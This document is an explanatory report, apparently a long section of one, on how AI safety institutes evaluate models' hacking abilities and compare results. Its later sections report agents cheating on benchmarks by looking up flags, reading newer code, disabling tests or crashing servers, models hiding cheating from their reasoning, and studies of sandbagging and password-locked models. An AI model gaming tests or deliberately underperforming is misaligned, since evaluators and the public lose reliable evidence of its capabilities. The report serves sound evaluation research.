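Some failures had little to do with the models' hacking skill. In one Intercode task that required downloading a file from the internet, both models failed all ten attempts. In a transcript the researchers examined, the sandbox could not find the website's address, although the file opened in an ordinary browser. In another task, the prompt called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail.

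To estimate how common such faults were, the researchers searched the baseline Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found matches in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's.

These figures are a rough guide, because a match does not prove that the fault caused the failure. "Timeout", for example, can mean that the agent started a calculation that was too slow to finish. Both models also worked in the same environment, so faults alone are unlikely to explain why one rate is three times the other. When the researchers used a language model to look for faults instead, it found broadly similar problems for both models. It reported trouble with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 harder tasks but in very few of the easier ones, which suggests that some tasks may have seemed hard because they were partly broken.

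Faults could matter more to the comparison than any of the prompt changes. In the baseline for the prompt tests, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts and Model F in 56.5%. Excluding the failed attempts with a keyword match would raise Model E to about 70% and Model F to about 68%, shrinking the gap from 11 points to about 2. This overcorrects, because it removes failures that would have happened anyway and keeps successes that involved a fault. The fault rates also come from runs at a different temperature.

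Some Intercode tasks are known to need internet access, so the version that Inspect Evals distributes leaves out 22 of the original 100. The exercise also used a reduced set of 79 tasks, but at least one of them still needed a download.

The fraud and data-leak part of the exercise had similar trouble with its simple scaffold and simulated tools. Agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks in English, which made their safety hard to judge because an agent that cannot use its tools may look safe. One simulated GitHub search tool did not accept common GitHub search terms, but agents kept using them. Some agents also recognised that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues recommend tools that behave like the real ones, controls that stop agents from getting stuck in loops, and a scaffold that records the agent's reasoning as well as its final action.

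### How far to trust the null results

The exercise is good evidence that these changes had no large effect on the two models' results, but much weaker evidence that prompts, tools and budgets are unimportant in general.

Cybench could show very little about the settings because it was too hard for both models. Model E's score of about 10% equals solving four of the 40 tasks every time. A bad setting could not lower that score by much, and a good one could raise it only if the model solved tasks that were probably far beyond it. Intercode was more informative because the models solved about half of its tasks on some attempts but not others, so the score could move in either direction.

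Seah and colleagues acknowledge that the confidence intervals were wide even with ten attempts per task, especially when they split the results by temperature, tools or prompt. An interval that includes zero may also include an effect large enough to matter. The report's main chart shows the intervals, but its text does not state their numerical limits for the prompt and tool effects, so readers cannot easily tell how large an effect the exercise ruled out.

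The members also had time for only two alternative prompts and two changes to the tools, all of them mild. Both prompts called for more structured reasoning, and neither addressed the most obvious failures in the transcripts. The agents had a tool called "give_up", which Model F often used long before its budget ran out. None of the variations removed that tool or told the agent to keep working. By METR's standard, giving up early would probably count as a spurious failure, which evaluators should fix before the real test.

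*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* reports ablation tests, which change one part of a finished agent at a time. No single setting looks decisive in these tests, but they show how small effects can add up. The Palisade researchers' best agent solved 81 of 85 Intercode tasks within five attempts. Removing its planning step, its extra software packages or its long time limit for commands lowered that total by three in each case. Cutting its limit from 30 turns to 10 lowered it by four, and going back to an older way of reading its commands lowered it by eight.

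Yet a basic agent using the same main model, GPT-4o, solved only 43 of the tasks, even with ten attempts at each, so the improvements together added 38. Some of that gain comes from changes the researchers did not test separately, such as adopting ReAct, and a little comes from using a stronger model for planning. But a tester who changed only one setting at a time could easily have underestimated how much a thorough redesign would help.

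### The recommended practices and what newer models changed

Seah and colleagues draw three practices from the hacking tests. The first is to try different settings on a few representative tasks before the full evaluation and choose the best settings for each model. Such a small trial can detect only large effects. With five tasks, ten attempts at each and a success rate of 50%, the difference between two settings has a standard error of up to 10 points. The trial would probably detect a drop as large as Model E's at high temperatures, but not the 5-point drops from the prompts.

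Seah and colleagues also recommend setting the token limit past the point of diminishing returns, which testers can find by first running a comparable model at several limits. This advice has held up better than the exercise's finding about where that point lies. Within months, UK AISI and Irregular found that newer models kept improving on hacking tasks up to 50 million tokens, ten times the largest budget in the exercise. Seah and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for more capable models.

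The finding still stands for Models E and F, but a plateau in one generation of models is a poor guide to the next. Even a trial on a recent model can be misleading. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), national institutes found in early 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of eight months in late 2025. At the faster rate, that length would grow about sixfold in a year. A tester should therefore use the strongest available model for the trial and set the limit well above its plateau.

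The finding that about half of the Intercode tasks had mixed results may also hold less well for newer models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models were more consistent on most of the benchmarks they analysed. Repeated attempts are still necessary, though, because tasks at the edge of a model's ability are still likely to give mixed results.

Later evidence qualifies the results for prompts and tools but doesn't directly overturn them. The 2026 scaffold studies found large effects for some models, but they made bigger changes and mostly used software and office tasks. To settle the question for hacking, testers would need to repeat the exercise with current models, harder tasks and changes to several settings at once.

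The remaining recommendation is to make sure agents have everything they need to complete every task. Reading transcripts after the test helps, but finding faults beforehand is better. UK AISI's *Cybench*, a guide to running that benchmark in Inspect, explains how to run a known solution to each task that has one and check that it works. If a known solution fails in the same sandbox the agent uses, the environment is probably at fault.

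Seah and colleagues suggest considering whether to exclude results from tasks where agents repeatedly fail because of a fault. The tester should base that decision on the fault itself and apply it to every model. Excluding a task only for the models that failed it would raise their scores and make the comparison unfair to a model that had found a way around the fault.

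## Comparing results from different institutes

In the 2025 exercise, the testers agreed on a common baseline before they began. Most published results come from institutes working separately, so readers must work out afterwards why two results differ. If both institutes tested the same version of one model, the difference must come from the access, the settings, the test environment, the scoring or chance, rather than the model's ability. If the institutes disagree about which of two models is better, one model may really be stronger, but any of those causes could also have reversed the order.

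### How two budgets can reverse a ranking

In this invented example, two institutes test models X and Y on the same 100 tasks, with one attempt per task. The institutes use the same scaffold but different token budgets.

| | Model X | Model Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute A, 2 million tokens | 30% | 25% | X by 5 points |
| Institute B, 50 million tokens | 35% | 55% | Y by 20 points |

Both institutes can be right, because Y improves much more than X with a larger token budget. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the budget, X gains about 3.6 points for each tenfold increase in tokens and Y gains about 21.5. X is then the better choice for budgets below about 3.8 million tokens, and Y is better for larger ones.

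However, the evidence for X's lead is weak. With 100 tasks, the gap between two such scores has a standard error of 6 to 7 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be chance. Y's 20-point lead is nearly three times its standard error. These results suggest that Y is stronger at 50 million tokens and that the two are hard to separate at 2 million.

The danger is greater if each institute has tested only one of the models. Suppose A has published only Y's score and B only X's. A reader comparing the two reports sees 35% for X and 25% for Y and concludes that X leads by 10 points, although X would trail by 20 points if both models had budgets of 50 million tokens.

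### A procedure for results that disagree

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least. The first two need only good records, while the fourth needs new runs.

1. Match the model and the access. Check that both institutes tested the same version, with the same safeguards and reasoning effort, and find out who hosted it. If the versions differ, the two results describe different systems and may both be correct.
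2. Line up the settings. List the tasks, scaffold, tools, prompt, token budget, attempts, submissions and scoring rule for each institute, and mark every item as the same, different or unknown.
3. Read the transcripts, starting with tasks that one institute's agent solved and the other's did not. Look for broken tools, early stops, refusals and shortcuts.
4. Rerun a shared subset of tasks. Each institute runs the subset with its own setup and then with the other's.
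5. Attribute any remaining gap between two models to capability, and state the conditions under which it appeared.

In the invented example, the second step may resolve the disagreement. If Institute B recorded when each attempt first succeeded, it can calculate its scores at 2 million tokens without new runs. If they are near 30% for X and 25% for Y, the token budget explains the whole disagreement. If Y instead scores 40% at 2 million tokens, something else at Institute B is raising its score, and the institutes should examine the transcripts next.

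Swapping setups in the fourth step helps find the cause of the difference in scores. If B's scaffold and prompt raise the score at both institutes, the setup is the cause. If each institute's score stays the same with either setup, the cause is more likely to be the hosting, the sandbox or the grader.

The institutes should draw the shared subset at random. If they choose only tasks on which they disagreed, some of the disagreement will disappear on a rerun because part of it was luck. With thirty tasks and five attempts at each, the difference between two setups would have a standard error of up to about 6 points, which is small enough to detect a 15-point effect but not a 5-point one.

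### The November 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes followed much of this procedure in their first joint test. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public question-and-answer benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The benchmarks were already too easy to reveal much about the model, but the institutes wanted to learn about testing together. Their experts met weekly and recorded the prompts, temperature and output limits they chose.

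On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing. Their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and different ways of extracting its final answer. Either difference can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

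The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores is about twice its standard error. It may be chance, or it may come from the worked examples, since the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight and the British team apparently did not.

The disagreement on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, arose instead because the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

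| Institute | Worked examples | Written reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Prescriptive | 82.7 |

The American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team after spending extra time tuning its prompt for this benchmark. Its score shows what the model could do with that help and was not the result of a bug. Because the team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the pilot cannot show how much each contributed to the lead. The members found it more informative to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies than to choose one. They also discussed registering the design of future tests in advance.

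### Singapore and South Korea in 2026

The same problems are harder to trace in agent tests, which have more parts. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) describes a test that the Singaporean and Korean institutes each built separately. Agents carried out 12 office and customer-service tasks, six designed by each institute, while handling sensitive information. One task was to arrange a meeting without revealing internal notes to the other company.

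The institutes in Singapore and Korea used the same three models, the same scoring criteria and the same AI judge, and ran each task ten times with each model. Both used a ReAct loop, but each wrote its own software, and they set up the tools and connected the simulated user to the agent differently. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps, while Korea stopped it after 150 messages.

The scores and some of the rankings differed. On the six Korean tasks, Model A met 86.4% of the correctness criteria in Singapore's runs, ranking last, and 90.2% in Korea's runs, ranking first. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software, even on the same scenarios.

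Part of the disagreement comes from how the institutes counted unfinished runs. Singapore's limit stopped 17 of its 180 runs on the Korean tasks, while Korea's limit stopped none. The published rates leave out the 17 stopped runs. The table shows how often the agents met every correctness criterion on these tasks, and its final column counts Singapore's stopped runs as failures.

| Model | Korea's runs | Singapore's runs, as published | Singapore's runs, stopped runs counted as failures |
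|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70.0% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| B | 66.7% | 74.5% | 68.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 65.4% | 56.7% |

The gap between the institutes falls from 15.4 to 6.7 points for Model C and from 7.8 to 1.6 for Model B. The raw counts of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe, a stricter measure, almost match. Singapore recorded 12, 20 and 10 for the three models, and Korea recorded 12, 19 and 11. Most of the stopped runs probably came from a flight-booking task that averaged up to 59 turns, close to Singapore's limit.

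Differences in counting do not fully explain the gap between the institutes' results. Neither institute stopped any runs on the six Singaporean tasks, yet Model B was fully correct in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. It was almost perfectly safe in both, so the difference was in how often it completed the task. The tools or the simulated user may have caused this. In some transcripts, the model playing the user invented approvals or started acting as the assistant. Baek and colleagues wanted to observe the tasks under different conditions and did not swap parts between the two systems, so the cause remains unknown.

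Comparing safety scores also requires checking which criteria each score leaves out. The institutes excluded safety criteria that a run never reached, because an agent that never sends an email, for example, can't leak anything in it. For Model C on the Korean tasks, this removed 19.1% of the criteria in Korea's runs and 2.5% in Singapore's, so its two safety scores cover noticeably different situations.

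### Three estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro

UK AISI and CAISI both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in 2026. CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. UK AISI found it comparable, on its narrow hacking tasks, to a closed model released five months earlier. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own results as showing a gap of only about two months. The table lists the settings that each institute published with its results.

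| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the estimate | Hacking only | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| Hacking tasks | 70 tasks of its own | 285 difficult challenges, with DeepSeek's score estimated from a subset |
| Token budget for hacking tasks | 2.5 million per attempt | 1 million "weighted" tokens |
| Attempts per task | 5 | Not stated |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Inspect's ReAct agent |
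| Reasoning effort | Not stated | Maximum |
| Hosting | A provider other than DeepSeek | Run by CAISI on cloud hardware |
| Refusals | Repeated the attempt | Not stated |
| Submissions allowed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Internet access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Closest earlier model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |

Even the budgets are hard to compare. CAISI explains its weighted tokens in the appendix to an earlier report, and a reader can't assume that 1 million of them equal 40% of the British budget. Several other rows are blank for one institute or both. Fuller disclosure is possible, since the report on the two institutes' joint test of OpenAI's o1 (US AISI, 2024) has separate sections on agent design, task iterations and cost, uncertainty, and sampling settings.

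The estimates of five and eight months don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. CAISI's estimate covers software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. Each field counts equally, so hacking and abstract reasoning, with one benchmark each, make up two-fifths of the result. Even UK AISI's estimate depends on the test. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek's model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

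CAISI's disagreement with DeepSeek is also largely about the choice of benchmarks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek's model beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and nearly matched it on science questions. It trailed by 14 points on hacking, 16 on moving software between programming languages and 17 on abstract reasoning. A suite with more mathematics would therefore show a smaller gap. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing the results, which protects against choosing benchmarks that make a model look weak. The suite also included non-public tasks, which a developer could not easily have trained on.

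Settings could still account for part of the gap. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. It made the comparison consistent by using the same scaffold and controlling the budget for every model, but these settings could still lower the score of DeepSeek's model more than its rivals' scores.

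Someone who suspects this could rerun the three agent benchmarks with several scaffolds and larger token budgets. The abstract-reasoning gap would probably remain, since that benchmark apparently involved no agent scaffold. A larger budget may not help much on hacking either, since UK AISI's comparison gave the same result at 50 million tokens.

CAISI's earlier report on another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, is harder to check. CAISI gave the model 40.0% on Cybench and 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws, but referred readers to its previous DeepSeek report for the method. Readers have to assume that the prompts, budgets and benchmark versions had not changed.

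UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly and reported a single set of results, so there is no conflict to explain, but also no independent check. Because of how the model was hosted, they could run only a selection of tests. CAISI based its overall estimate of the model's hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 software flaws, so the estimate has a wider margin of error than those for other models. On that benchmark, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on 20 flaws on average. The published account gives the token limit and number of attempts for the cyber range but not for this benchmark.

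### Differences in access

Two institutes can use identical settings and still test different systems. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words. White-box access covers the model's full internals and lets the tester train the model further.

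A model may change between a test before release and one afterwards. UK AISI found that the first version of Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the first version, but that difference alone is weak evidence that the model improved. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 26% of the time.

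Early access also tends to be short. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute that gets the model a month later can debug its scaffold and repeat failed runs, so it may report a higher score for the same version.

Safeguards can lower a score by making the model refuse. Developers often provide CAISI with models whose safeguards are reduced or removed, according to ExecutiveGov, and UK AISI can turn off the filters that block hacking requests. A university testing the public version may record a refusal on the same task, so the two results measure different things. The difference is usually smaller for open-weight models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's tasks, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusals.

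A model's written reasoning can help testers tell whether an agent failed because it lacked an idea, declined to continue or misunderstood the task. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. If a developer gives one institute the full reasoning and another only a summary, the first can more easily find and fix problems with its setup.

Fine-tuning can make a larger difference. A tester who can train the model on hacking exercises, or train away its refusals, may find abilities that prompting does not bring out. Anyone with enough hardware and skill can fine-tune an open-weight model, but fine-tuning a closed model requires the developer's permission. Evaluators should therefore report scores from fine-tuned models separately from scores obtained by prompting.

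The Network has warned that the company hosting the model can also degrade it. CAISI checked its own installation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. This check takes little effort and can catch a badly configured model. But the questions are short, so it could miss faults that appear only in long runs or when the model calls tools. Reproducing the developer's score on a few agent tasks would be a stronger check.

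### What transcripts reveal about a gap

The settings describe only what a tester intended to run, so the transcripts are needed to see what happened. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by UK AISI researchers, argues that a record of passes and failures can misstate ability. The score may be too high if the agent took shortcuts, or too low if the benchmark has faults.

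One institute's setup can raise a model's score while another's lowers it. In an invented example, two institutes test one model on the same 100 tasks, 50 of which it can solve as intended. At the first institute, the agent has internet access and finds published answers to four more tasks, so it scores 54%. At the second, a faulty Python tool loses the output of long calculations, so the model fails six tasks it could have solved and scores 44%. The 10-point gap comes entirely from the difference in setups.

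Transcripts show the causes, but correcting the scores usually takes new runs. The second institute must repair the tool and repeat the affected tasks. The first could mark the four looked-up answers as failures, which gives the right total in this example. In a real test, though, the agent might have solved one of those tasks without looking up the answer, so rerunning them without internet access is better.

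CAISI has found the first kind of problem in its own results. It built a tool that uses a language model to search old transcripts for cheating, and people then checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman, describing the work for CAISI in 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester implemented it. They give the following lower limits.

| Benchmark | What agents did | Share of attempts that succeeded this way |
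|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Read newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The averages don't show how much the models differ. Of the four Cybench cases CAISI found, the three mentioned earlier came from GPT-5, one came from o3, and none came from the other nine models in that analysis. If GPT-5 had made one attempt at each of the 40 tasks, three looked-up flags would have raised its score by as much as 7.5 percentage points. With five attempts per task, they would have raised it by at most 1.5 points. Such cases can therefore distort a comparison even when they are rare overall.

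On CVE-Bench, the problem was more with the tasks. The agent is supposed to exploit a particular flaw, but the grader checks only for an effect such as an unresponsive server. GPT-4o made one server unresponsive by flooding it with random data. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks. The benchmark's developers have since released a corrected version, so two institutes may now get different results only because one still uses the old tasks.

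Turning off internet access is not always a good solution, because agents may need it to install software. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified for this reason, but o3 used the installation tools to download a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair and read the solution there. A tester could instead provide the necessary packages in advance, or allow downloads of approved versions only. Even without internet access, agents can find leaked answers inside the test environment. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a Cybench flag in a configuration file there.

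According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents on its cyber ranges could normally use the open internet, partly to download tools. In some runs during the incident, a misconfigured prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation. Range results from before and after this change may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

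British and American figures on cheating measure different things. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts to break the rules, whether or not they worked. Across five models, the rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. CAISI's much lower figures count only successes. In one analysis of its Cybench transcripts, every model tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and none succeeded. The difference between the two sets of figures is therefore not evidence that agents cheat more in British tests.

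UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no successful cheating in the scores it has reported. But its automated monitor can miss cases, and questioning the models is no substitute, because they described their attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often wrote nothing about it in their reasoning.

Two institutes comparing transcripts should use the same search tool and rules on both sets. Otherwise, the institute with the better search method will remove more successes and report lower scores. Both institutes also need the context of each run. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends understanding the model's settings, the scaffold, the available tools, the prompts and the error messages before interpreting a log. It uses Cybench to demonstrate log analysis as a quality check before interpreting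 the scores.

Agreeing on what counts as cheating can be harder than finding it in transcripts. UK AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or explicitly forbidden. One institute may allow agents to read general security guides online, while another bans all internet searches. The same transcript could then count as a legitimate success at the first institute and as cheating at the second. Hamin and Edelman suggest agreeing on what agents may do on each benchmark, so that different rules do not affect the scores.

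### Classified testing in the United States

Since June 2026, this procedure has been impossible to apply to some American tests. An executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

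The order makes only some American evaluations secret. The classified process covers hacking, and the text contains nothing about classifying tests of biological or chemical risks. The order also allows the agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". CAISI's agreements with developers already provided for some testing in classified environments before the order.

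In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings, and asked the administration to let it continue where possible. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out four weeks later, so CAISI was still publishing some findings then. By November, according to press reports, it no longer published reports on particular systems.

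*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed the new programme's voluntary testing framework by early August. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that, later that month, the NSA's deputy director described the agency's role in the programme but did not name the participating companies.

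Governments that share classified information could still compare settings and transcripts privately, but outside researchers can't unless the agencies release them. If UK AISI published a score for a new model and an American official said only that the model had passed or failed a classified threshold, nobody outside the two governments could tell whether the findings agreed.

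## Judging a finding of no dangerous capability

Two institutes can agree on a result and both be wrong if neither found the prompt or scaffold the model needed to perform the task. The mistake matters most when they report that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because a developer may then release the model with weaker safeguards.

### The argument and its premises

A negative finding usually supports an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches the idea: if a system is too weak to do serious harm even when it tries, the risk is acceptable. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work out such an argument for hacking. They begin with a risk model, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, someone without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.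 They then choose tasks to represent that danger and set a score that the model must stay below. In simplified form, the argument has four premises:

1. The tasks stand for the danger, so a model that could cause the harm would succeed at them.
2. The model failed the tasks.
3. The tester tried at least as hard to bring out the ability as a likely attacker would.
4. The model did not hold back.

If all four are true, the model probably can't help that attacker cause that harm. The conclusion doesn't extend to kinds of attack that nobody has thought to test. Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release for those, but acknowledge that harm could happen faster than anyone can respond.

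The first premise fails if the tasks are harder than the real attack or omit the step where the model would help most. Goemans and colleagues therefore start with the easiest attacks that would do serious harm. They also warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may favour tasks the model does badly on.

Underelicitation undermines the third premise but not the second. The model did fail, but an attacker with a better setup might succeed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw, on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. A reader of the first result could easily have concluded that the model was almost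 useless for this kind of attack.

The cause may also be outside the tester's control. Charnock and colleagues point out that limits on how often a tester can query a model may leave too few runs for a statistically significant result.

### Why failure is usually weaker evidence than success

One valid success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that it did not do so with the settings used on that occasion. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on ability but not an upper one, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything a model can do.

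The success has to be valid, so someone should first check the transcript for cheating. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how much this check matters. If a testing procedure produces a false success 1% of the time, one reproduced success can multiply the odds that the model has the ability by about 100.

The value of a failure depends on how often the procedure would reveal the ability in a model that has it. If that probability is *q*, and a model without the ability always fails, then:

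odds of ability after a failure = odds before × (1 − *q*)

Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely to have an ability as not. If the test would reveal the ability 80% of the time, a failed test lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 17%. If the scaffold is so poor that the test would reveal the ability only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. Repeating the test helps if the earlier failures were bad luck, but not if the prompt never works with this model.

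A clean result can be strong evidence about a model's common behaviour under fixed conditions. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives a harmful answer, 1% of the time or 0.5%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise almost fourteenfold, a bigger shift than a single harmful answer would cause. But Kaur finds that a clean result provides almost no evidence about whether anyone could get a dangerous result by any method.

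### What zero successes can rule out

Suppose an agent fails a task ten times in a row. The highest success rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate *u* at which ten failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *u*)^10 = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

An agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time, so a test of ten attempts could easily miss the capability. An attacker who tried twenty times would still have a 64% chance of at least one success. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers of attempts.

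| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate at 95% confidence | Attacker's chance over 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | 64% |
| 299 | 1% | 18% |
| 1,170 | 0.26% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 58 failed attempts for each attempt the attacker will make. A tester can afford this if the attacker gets one try, but if the attacker gets twenty, testing would cost almost $12,000 per task at $10 a run.

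Pooling tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If an agent fails all five attempts at each of 70 tasks, the 350 failures show that its average success rate is below about 0.9%. But its rate on any one of those tasks could be as high as 45%, and an attacker may need only one technique that works.

Published results of zero also rest on very different numbers of attempts. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited zero or near-zero results from several AI companies. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's covered a set of tasks, each scored as solved if any of 30 attempts worked. In a Gemini report, Google ran 5 to 30 attempts per challenge, depending on its complexity. An unsolved challenge in that report could have a true success rate of up to 45% if it was attempted 5 times, or up to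 about 10% if it was attempted 30 times. Readers can't calculate this upper limit without knowing the number of attempts.

These figures describe only what would happen if someone repeated the same test with the same prompt, scaffold and budget. A thousand failures with a broken tool, for example, give a very precise estimate of how the model performs with that tool, but they don't show how it would perform with a working one.

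### Experiments with hidden abilities

Experiments with password-locked models show how well elicitation recovers a known ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them on prompts without the password.

When the task required a long answer, such as writing code or solving a mathematics problem, one correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. When the examples came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the tested model's true level, however many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens a conclusion Anthropic drew in 2024, when it tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities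 after fine-tuning it on examples from an earlier Claude model.

If testers have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer, they can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in criticising code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. Hard hacking tasks probably have the same problem, because an agent that never finds the flag gets no reward.

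*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also studied whether testers can recover locked abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), researchers from UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their ability, and the other team had to identify those two.

With 160 hours and no fine-tuning, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. Prompting misled the team because some honest models improved more with new prompts than one of the models that was hiding its ability. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, the team classified two models correctly, which was still worse than chance.

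Fine-tuning was much better at recovering hidden abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. Training on one correct example from the same task restored the full performance of both models that were holding back. But it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding abilities. Training on different tasks, or training the model not to refuse, was less reliable.

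One of the two models hid its ability on Intercode, the set of hacking tasks used in the 2025 joint exercise. Training on a single example raised its score there by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so the training probably also taught it some new skill. The researchers found this only after the contest, because the team had run out of time to set up training for tasks that use tools. An institute with a few days of access before a release could easily run out of time too.

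For a finding of no dangerous capability, recovering an ability matters more than detecting that the model hid it. If the score stays well below the threshold after careful fine-tuning, the tester has less need to know whether the model was hiding anything. If fine-tuning raises the score above the threshold, an attacker who can fine-tune the model could get the ability too, whether it was hidden or newly taught.

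The experiments covered ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate how often real tests would miss a hidden ability. Abilities locked by fine-tuning may also be unusually easy to recover. In a small experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Recovering a password-locked ability is also little evidence of what better tools or a better scaffold would add.

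### Models that hold back

The fourth premise would fail if a model sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately performed below its ability. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. A year later, Taylor and colleagues wrote that leading models already had many of the necessary abilities, such as behaving differently during a test and imitating a weaker system. The models in their study sandbagged because the researchers had trained them to, so the results don't show how common sandbagging is in ordinary models.

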